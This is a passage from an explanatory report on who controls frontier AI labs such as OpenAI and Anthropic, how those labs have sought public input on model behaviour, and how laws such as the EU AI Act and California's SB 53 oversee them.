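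OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the business. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the foundation may appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers this arrangement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the charity mainly handing out grants.

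The public came closer to having a say in this case than in any other where a lab changed its own structure. Voters can remove an attorney general, and ordinary charities could write to one. But the officials negotiated in private and published the terms only after agreeing on them. They were also enforcing charity law, so they had more reason to ask who controlled OpenAI's assets than how its chatbot should treat teenagers, which the law gave them little reason to consider.

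The terms may not last either. Harvard's Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. A citizens' group could ask both offices now whether they would invite public comment before agreeing to any change.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. According to the California memorandum, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

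OpenAI's commercial board can remove Altman, and the foundation's directors, who choose their own successors, can remove the commercial board. Many of those directors also sit on the commercial board, so they are often supervising themselves. Aprill worries that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI has reduced the overlap between its two boards where it matters most for safety. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote. A reporter could ask Kolter whether the committee has ever delayed a model or changed the conditions of its release. If he said it had never needed to, the reporter still wouldn't know whether the committee could use that power in practice.

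### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, has five trustees who elect some of the company's directors and cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic presents the trust in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a way to align its governance with its mission. The company's lawyers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

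The experiment included what the lawyers called a failsafe, which let a large enough majority of shareholders override the trustees. The majority required would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, points out that this power could matter even if shareholders never used it, because trustees who feared it might avoid annoying them. Anthropic had not published the exact percentages, so outsiders couldn't tell how serious the threat was.

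The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it can still lose its majority if one of those seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October one of the four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie under the rules then in force. An investigator should therefore count the directors in office as well as the seats.

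Existing trustees choose future ones, and the founders helped select the first group. The law professor Kevin Frazier, whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, called relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The public had no part in choosing the current four (one seat is empty), who are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

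### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its seven co-founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share.

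| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
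| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

The 50.1% and the trust's majority apply to different votes, so adding them together would be a mistake. The co-founders' share decides general shareholder resolutions and elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Here is how a vote on an ordinary resolution could go.

| Situation | For | Against | Result |
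|---|---|---|---|
| All Class A shares for, founders' share against | 49.9% | 50.1% | Fails |
| All Class A shares against, founders' share for | 50.1% | 49.9% | Passes |
| Class A splits 60–40, founders cannot agree | 60% | 40% | Passes |

The last row reflects a rule for deadlocks. If a majority of the co-founders can't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and the other shareholders can then decide the result. This will seldom happen while all seven co-founders remain, because one side will have at least four votes unless someone abstains.

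Outside shareholders have less than 49.9% of the vote, because the co-founders also own Class A shares. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion together. He also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The co-founders therefore own about a tenth of the company and at least a tenth of Class A. Voting together, they would have about 55% of the votes or more. Giving away the 80% of their stock that each has pledged would not affect the 50.1%.

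New investors cannot gain a majority of the votes by buying shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares, around 7% of the company, at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. If it sold ten times as many, Class A would still have only 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

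Shareholders can still sell their shares, read the company's financial reports and, in some cases, sue. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. In Delaware, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that balance if together they own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. A mother who thinks Claude gave her son dangerous advice is among the people whose interests the directors must consider, but she can't bring this kind of suit unless she and her fellow plaintiffs own enough stock.

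### Where control of Anthropic could move next

The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends partly on the founders and staff. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares thus give them a formal role, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten mass resignation to exert influence.

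Control would shift towards the trust if the founders left. Their special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the holding company for a period of 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make replacing the directors slower. Ordinary shareholders would gain votes, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

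Anthropic's executives decide how to train and sell Claude. Neither the trust nor the founders' holding company decides what Claude may say. The trustees choose directors, who supervise the executives. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy, according to the prospectus. Before the offering, the trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

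It is less clear who makes the final decision on a release. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy gave such decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", but an aide would need to check whether the current version still does. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee came from the trust's side of the board. The committee on nominations and corporate governance includes Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust.

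loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which were still secret in early October, and thought the share sale might bring them out. A reporter should look for both among the exhibits to the final prospectus. Without them, outsiders can describe the trust's powers but can't be sure what might limit their use.

### Alphabet and Meta

Founder control is common among large technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's count that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, where proposals for equal voting rights have failed even though large majorities of outside shareholders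 voted for them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The foundation | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Page and Brin, if they agree | Zuckerberg |
| Who can remove those people | Other foundation directors | Trustees choose their successors; founders and staff can together overrule the trust | Nobody, while they keep their shares | Nobody, while he keeps his shares |
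| Body with a duty to a public mission | The foundation and the company | The trust and the company | None | None |
| Outside authority over the structure | Two attorneys general | None comparable | None comparable | None comparable |

It is easier to see who controls Alphabet and Meta, because one or two people can decide any shareholder vote. Their charters contain nothing like OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. But those bodies don't give the public a vote either, so a citizen who objects to a release has no more formal power at Anthropic than at Meta.

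OpenAI began as a charity, so elected officials had a legal say in its restructuring. Anthropic was never a charity, and it could give its founders 50.1% of the votes with its shareholders' consent.

### When Anthropic decided who could use Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

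Some security specialists welcomed the head start for defenders, while others suspected that the warnings were partly marketing. The restriction may well have been wise, but Anthropic chose which organisations to protect first, and no American regulator had to approve the list. A regional hospital that was left off had nowhere to appeal and had to hope that its software suppliers were on the list.

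Anthropic had an earlier dispute with the elected US government. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in March.

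Many people admired Anthropic for giving up business to keep its limits on government use. Its critics replied that a private company shouldn't restrict what an elected government may lawfully do. Both sides had a point about democracy. The government was elected, but an administration can win an election without asking voters about autonomous weapons. Congress could have settled the matter by writing the limits into law or rejecting them after a debate. Without a law, the outcome depended on a contract negotiation and then on a court.

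When a lab decides who gets access, an investigator should record who made the decision, whether any law already covered the question, and whether people who were refused access could appeal. The investigator should do this even if they agree with the decision, because the same executives could make the opposite choice next year through the same process.

### Staff pressure and whistleblowers

Employees have changed labs' decisions more visibly than any group of users. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the limits Anthropic sought.

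Staff have this influence because they are hard to replace, but they don't represent the public. They are paid much more than most people, many own stock in their employer, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to restore a chief executive. Their leverage could also shrink. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. If a lab comes to need fewer researchers as a result, a walkout would do it less harm.

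Whistleblowers can tell outsiders what a lab would rather keep private. In 2024 it emerged that departing OpenAI employees had risked losing stock they had already earned if they didn't sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on labs to let staff raise concerns about risks without retaliation.

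California's SB 53 now protects lab employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But an engineer who learns that a chatbot gives teenagers harmful diet advice probably wouldn't be protected, because that harm isn't catastrophic as the act defines it. Other California law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries people about AI is legal.

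A reporter judging a lab's policy on raising concerns should ask which employees it covers, which subjects they may raise, and whether they may speak to anyone outside the lab. Even under a good policy, the public depends on an insider who notices the problems outsiders would notice and is willing to risk a career to raise them.

### Whether founders and trusts protect safety

Supporters of these structures argue that ordinary shareholders would push a lab to release models too early. Investors who have just paid $83 a share want the price to rise, and a delayed release could lower it. If they controlled the board, they could replace a chief executive who delayed a model for more testing. The founders' 50.1% prevents that, and the trust's trustees, who have no money at stake, choose most of the board. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards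 of our mission".

The refusal to drop the limits on military use is some evidence for this view because it put revenue at risk, but it came before the share sale. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics think being a public company will test the commitment to safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests the sharper test of whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after the company misses a revenue target.

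The founders also face financial pressure. At the offering price, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion. Pledging to give away 80% weakens the personal motive, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price. A lab also needs investors' money, even when investors can't vote. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a long pause would be extremely expensive whoever held the votes.

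Insulation from investors also protects bad decisions. If the founders misjudged a risk, outside shareholders could not replace them, and the trustees might not know enough to object. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", which is a fair criticism of any structure that depends on its members staying wise.

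Equal voting rights would move power from seven founders to investment funds and wealthy individuals, not to the public. These investors have no duty to the people AI affects and good reason to prefer faster growth, so someone who fears a reckless release might reasonably prefer the founders. But the founders would still answer to nobody outside the company. If nobody can remove them, the public has no say in their decisions, however good their intentions.

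Labs could answer part of that objection without handing control to investors. Anthropic could let an outside public body nominate one of its five trustees, and OpenAI could do the same for a seat on its foundation's board. Both could publish their reasons for each major release, along with any dissent from their safety staff. Legislators and journalists would then have a named person to question and written reasons to check, though no outsider would gain the power to stop a release.

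## Judging a lab's requests for public input

Some labs ask the public how their models should behave. The lab itself runs the exercise, decides what to do with the answers and writes the account of it. A reporter reading that account, or a citizens' group deciding whether to take part, can ask five questions.

1. Who chose the topic? Compare it with the decisions the lab was facing at the time. A lab that asks about its chatbot's manners while it decides whether to release a risky model has kept the larger question for itself.
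2. Who took part? Look for the number of people, their countries and languages, and how the lab found them. A survey of users will miss a job applicant whom an employer's model rejected.
3. What could participants change? They might rank finished answers, write rules, or say that the product shouldn't exist.
4. Did the company have to respond? Look for a promise it made before it saw the results. Afterwards, it already knows whether a reply would be awkward.
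5. Did the company repeat the exercise? Labs replace their models within months, so opinions about a 2023 chatbot are a poor guide to the rules for a 2026 one.

### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries applied. The winners developed ways of consulting people, but OpenAI did not ask them to settle any particular rule. One team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it answers divisive questions, such as a request for advice about an abortion. It then mapped which values participants thought were wiser than others. About 89% considered the final map fair, even if it didn't rank their own value highest.

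OpenAI also reported problems with the grant projects: opinions could change from day to day, and people whom teams recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. It had said at the start that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to continue the work.

A separate exercise in June 2023 gave participants more control over the topic. OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,000 Americans on what they wanted from AI. According to a transcript published by PDIS, a digital team in Taiwan's government, the people surveyed helped set the agenda for an online forum, and OpenAI responded to the findings in an open report. In most of the other exercises, the company had chosen the topic before participants joined.

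### How Anthropic trained a model on public votes

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, also from 2023, went further than other exercises because the public's rules were used to train a working model. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a written list of principles. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it tested what would happen if ordinary people wrote the principles instead. The work had six steps.

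1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults to match the population on age, sex, income and region. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI.
2. Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on one another's statements. They started from 21 statements written by the organisers and could add their own. In all, 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, so a typical participant judged only a fraction of the list.
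3. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically impossible to follow.
4. Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the organisers kept the statements that did well in both.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". This produced a constitution of 75 principles.
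6. They trained a model on it. In this method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and those choices guide further training. For comparison, the organisers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

The method of selecting statements affects which rules are kept. Suppose 1,000 participants fall into groups of 700 and 300. Statement A has the support of 98% of the larger group but 40% of the smaller one, or about 81% overall. Statement B has 75% support in both groups. A simple vote would rank A first. Polis in effect multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, which gives 0.39 for A and 0.56 for B, so it ranks B first.

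This protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but it also removes subjects on which people disagree. The public constitution left out both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A chatbot will sometimes have to favor one side, and the public constitution offers no guidance on which.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's principles emphasised impartial answers and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on general knowledge and school mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test for stereotypes about nine traits, such as age and disability, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias. The organisers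 could therefore say that public input had not made the model worse. But none of these tests involved asking the participants whether the finished model behaved as they had wanted.

Anthropic used very little of the result in its products. The thousand people who took part in 2023 had unusual influence over one of the models, but Anthropic built both for research, and customers would never use them. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document. Its staff wrote the document and asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, but held no public vote on it.

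### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has repeated its exercises more often. Its Community Forums are deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to run. In the first large one, in December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. A year later, nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user).

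At the forum on chatbots, majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations and act like a human, as long as users knew. These answers came too late to decide whether Meta would build human-like chatbots, because it had launched a set of AI characters with the faces of celebrities in September 2023, weeks before the forum. The results could still have affected how clearly Meta labelled the characters. To show this, Meta would have to point to a label or setting that it changed because of the forum.

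Meta chose the topics for its forums and did not commit to adopting the results. The forums did better than most on recruitment because they included people from countries that AI companies seldom consult. They also gave participants time to hear opposing arguments.

### How OpenAI used 1,000 people's rankings

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said it wanted much broader public input into future versions and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It reported results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025).

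The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They never reviewed the Spec itself. Staff chose the prompts, which were on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and OpenAI looked for where the two rankings differed.

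People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. This doesn't mean that 80% of people support OpenAI's rules, because nobody asked them that. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random rankings would match people's 50% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's even where the Spec's wording was vague. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

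Staff and a reasoning model turned those disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new wording clarified that this meant content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. OpenAI did not adopt two requests that many participants had supported. It rejected allowing political content tailored to particular people because it thought this could enable targeted persuasion on a large scale, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards.

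OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the first request. Participants had ranked answers to individual prompts, and they weren't asked to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of ten million voters. But OpenAI had designed the exercise that way. It could have explained the risk of mass persuasion to participants and asked them again, and it says it didn't check its final proposals with them. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the best chance of changing the rules that mattered least to OpenAI.

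In January 2026 OpenAI published more of what participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Outsiders can now check OpenAI's reading of the survey, which most consultations don't allow. The data also show how much a summary can lose. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. One criterion was that the answer should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. Both had positive ratings. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and none of the four kept for this one mentions religion. Participants could not have discussed this disagreement because they never saw each other's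 criteria.

Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the first. They scored new answers against the criteria and checked whether people preferred the higher-scoring ones. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's average ranking for about three-quarters of pairs. So even a fair summary of what the crowd wants can be a weak guide to what one person wants. The returning participants ranked new answers, but OpenAI did not ask them whether its changes to the Spec reflected what they had meant.

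### Whether the public had a part in the October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision was an obvious occasion to ask the public which values the Spec should include.

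There is no sign that OpenAI consulted the public on the new text of its Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of the announcement, mentions no survey, vote or comment period. It says only that OpenAI will keep improving the Spec as it learns from "research, real-world use and feedback".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the company's usual procedure. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback can prompt updates, as can problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says it has made many changes because of outside feedback. Some of the public's earlier suggestions may therefore survive in the October text, but nobody outside the company approved it.

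Ordinary users might have had opinions on some of the choices in the revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar overall. But OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. It had also lowered the rank of a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz reports that this may make little practical difference.

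A reporter could ask OpenAI which of the October changes came from public input, since it published such a list in 2025. The reporter could also check whether the sentence on political content that came from the 2025 input is still in the Spec. This takes minutes because OpenAI publishes each version.

### Where the exercises stand on the IAP2 spectrum

IAP2's five levels, from "inform" to "empower", describe what an organiser promises about a decision. OpenAI's grants were not tied to a decision, so they don't fit any of the levels.

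| Exercise | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | None | The grants paid for research into methods |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Collaborate on the research model, at most consult on Claude | Participants' rules trained the first; Anthropic added one principle to the second |
| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–2024 | Consult, if Meta reports what changed | Meta heard people's views on subjects it had chosen |
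| Collective alignment, 2025 | Consult | OpenAI listed changes it adopted and rejected, with reasons |
| Model Spec revision, October 2026 | Inform | OpenAI explained the new text after approving it |

Anthropic's project has the highest level in the table, but its participants had little effect on what customers used. OpenAI's 2025 survey ranks lower, yet it slightly changed the rules for the models that customers use. An aide should write down the decision next to the level, because a "collaborate" rating for an experiment may be worth less to the public than a "consult" rating for a product.

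### Why staff inside labs struggle to involve the public

*Going public* (Groves, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines why labs rarely involve the public. It draws on interviews with three outside experts and nine people who had worked on public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees said that labs used participation methods occasionally and without common standards, and that people in the industry did not agree on what to call them.

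Staff who wanted to involve the public found that the work took a lot of time and money, and that managers and other teams often had different incentives. Some staff felt cut off from the people who built the products, so even a well-run workshop could produce findings that no engineer planned to use. Commercial secrecy also limited what staff could do, because a lab that won't tell outsiders about its next model can't easily ask them whether to build it. This may be one reason so many exercises deal with the behaviour of existing chatbots.

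Developers of general-purpose models also have trouble choosing whom to invite, because the models have no single use. A hospital that wants a model to sort its scans can invite patients, nurses and radiologists, but the developer of a model that also writes essays and screens job applicants would have to invite nearly everyone.

Groves describes the study as exploratory, and 12 interviews can't show how common each obstacle is. The interviews also took place before most of the exercises described here, so some labs may have improved since. But other evidence from the time is consistent with the study's findings. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022 and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, and these were the kind of staff who would have done such work. A citizens' group could ask a lab which product team has agreed to receive the results,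 and whether the budget covers a second round.

### A right to challenge the rules

Once a survey closes, the company decides whether to invite public comment again. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people also need ways to challenge a company's decisions without being invited, because any consultation leaves someone out. The company may recruit the wrong people or keep an awkward subject off the agenda, and a majority may not notice a harm that affects only a few people.

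A majority can miss such a harm, as the rule about dieting shows. Suppose a lab asks 1,000 people whether its chatbot should give teenagers calorie targets, and 20 of them have had an eating disorder. Even if all 20 objected, the lab could still report 98% support. A larger sample would not help, because the same small share of people would know about the danger.

Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for contestability. People must be able to organise, because a lab can easily overlook one mother's complaint, but a parents' association could collect 400 similar conversations and demand an answer. Power inside or around the company must be divided, so the team that wrote the rule about dieting does not also judge the complaint. The association also needs independent information, such as tests by researchers the lab does not pay. Without it, parents would have to take the lab's word that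 the 400 conversations were exceptions.

Published rules help with the last condition. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec lets people tell whether a chatbot's behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. A parent who objects to that behaviour then knows whether to ask for a correction or argue for a different rule. But the Spec does not oblige OpenAI to answer either request.

Meta's Oversight Board is a partial model. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on the post, unless that would break the law, and reply to its broader recommendations, though it can reject them. The board's members are experts, and Meta funds it through a trust, so this is a limited division of power. Still, a user can start a case without waiting for Meta to hold a forum.

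The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests a more democratic model for AI companies. A council of experts and members of the public, with changing membership, would consider the most divisive questions and might hold a seat on the company's board. The proposal doesn't specify whether the council's decisions would bind the company. A citizens' group should settle this first, since the council's one director could be outvoted every time. The Collective Intelligence Project has some interest in the matter because it has run exercises with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

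A right to challenge decisions has drawbacks. Well-organised campaigners could swamp a lab with complaints, and people tend to bring challenges only after someone has been harmed. Cohen and Suzor don't want everyone to be able to challenge every decision to the same degree, and they see the right to challenge as an addition to consultation. A feedback form may be enough for a rule about a chatbot's tone, but a rule that affects teenagers' health justifies an appeal to someone who did not write it.

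### Whether model behaviour is a reasonable place to start

Labs can reply that these exercises were experiments, and that critics are judging them as if they were elections. OpenAI called its 2025 survey "an early-stage experiment" and published a long list of its faults, including the small sample, the English requirement and the use of prompts chosen by staff. It would have been reckless to make the first such survey binding for a product used worldwide. Labs also learned useful things from the early work, such as how far online recruitment can distort a sample.

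Model behaviour is a sensible subject for a lab's first request for public input. People can compare two answers about abortion without knowing how a model works, and a lab can usually reverse a bad rule within weeks. Decisions about how a model should behave also rest largely on values, and engineers have no special authority on those. OpenAI writes that intelligence alone can't determine which ethical trade-offs a model should make, which is a good reason to ask people outside the lab.

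The reply weakens over time, because experiments are supposed to lead to something. OpenAI made progress between 2023 and 2025, moving from funding research into methods to changing its rules and explaining which requests it had refused. But in October 2026 it reorganised the whole document that sets out those rules, with no sign of a similar exercise. None of the main exercises let participants decide whether a lab should train a more capable model, how it should use one internally or when it should release one. Chatbot rules also do little for people whom AI affects in other ways, such as a translator who has lost her clients.

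A lab could make its claim to be experimenting easier to check by stating its next step in advance. Before its next survey, OpenAI could name one rule it is willing to change, tell participants the risks and let them discuss it. It could promise that if at least 70% of participants in every country still want the change, it will adopt the change within 60 days or publish a refusal signed by a named executive. It could also say which larger decision it would open to the public if the trial went well.

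## Comparing law, company rules and mixed systems

A lab may promise to open a larger decision to the public, but only a law can make it keep that promise. Most proposals for governing frontier AI follow one of four arrangements:

- A statute that a public agency enforces.
- A transparency law, which makes labs disclose what they do.
- Co-regulation, in which an industry body writes or applies rules under public supervision.
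- Private governance with legal incentives, in which the state gives companies a reason in law to accept private rules.

An aide or reporter can ask of each who writes the rules, where the public can enter and how the arrangement tends to fail.

### An agency behind the law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, and the elected European Parliament and the member states' governments amended and adopted it. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission supervises general-purpose models and can fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

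People outside the industry can write to members of the European Parliament during the debate on a bill. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the rules can also complain to a national authority. This right to complain is weaker for frontier models. Only businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office about its provider, so a start-up that uses the model could complain but the start-up's customers could not.

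A comparison of laws should record when each duty starts as well as when the legislature voted for it, because a duty protects nobody until it applies. The act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028, arguing that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Parliament and the member states had to consent, so elected politicians could have refused, but job applicants still go without the protections during any delay.

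The Commission can also act only on problems it hears about. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the unclear scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

### Disclosure in California and New York

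California's SB 53 requires large labs to publish and follow their own safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and Illinois has passed a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains California's reasoning. Labs hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their safeguards. Officials check what the labs report, and the evidence helps legislators decide what to require next.

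The public can take part both while a legislature debates such a law and while officials carry it out. California has yet to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. A citizens' group that missed the vote could still send officials its views on these decisions. SB 53 also gives the public a channel for reporting critical incidents, but the act covers catastrophic risks, so the mother who objects to a chatbot's diet advice could not use it. Only the attorney general can ask a court to fine a lab under the act.

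A transparency law fails when nobody acts on what labs disclose. California can't fine a lab for a weak framework, but critics can quote the framework when they ask for a stricter law.

Few people know enough to help run such a scheme, and they move between the organizations involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

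Every law of this kind must also define which labs it covers, and this determines whose safety framework the public gets to read. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same year, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $80 million today will cost $10 million in six years. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies according to, for example, their yearly spending on AI research.

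### Industry rules under a public supervisor

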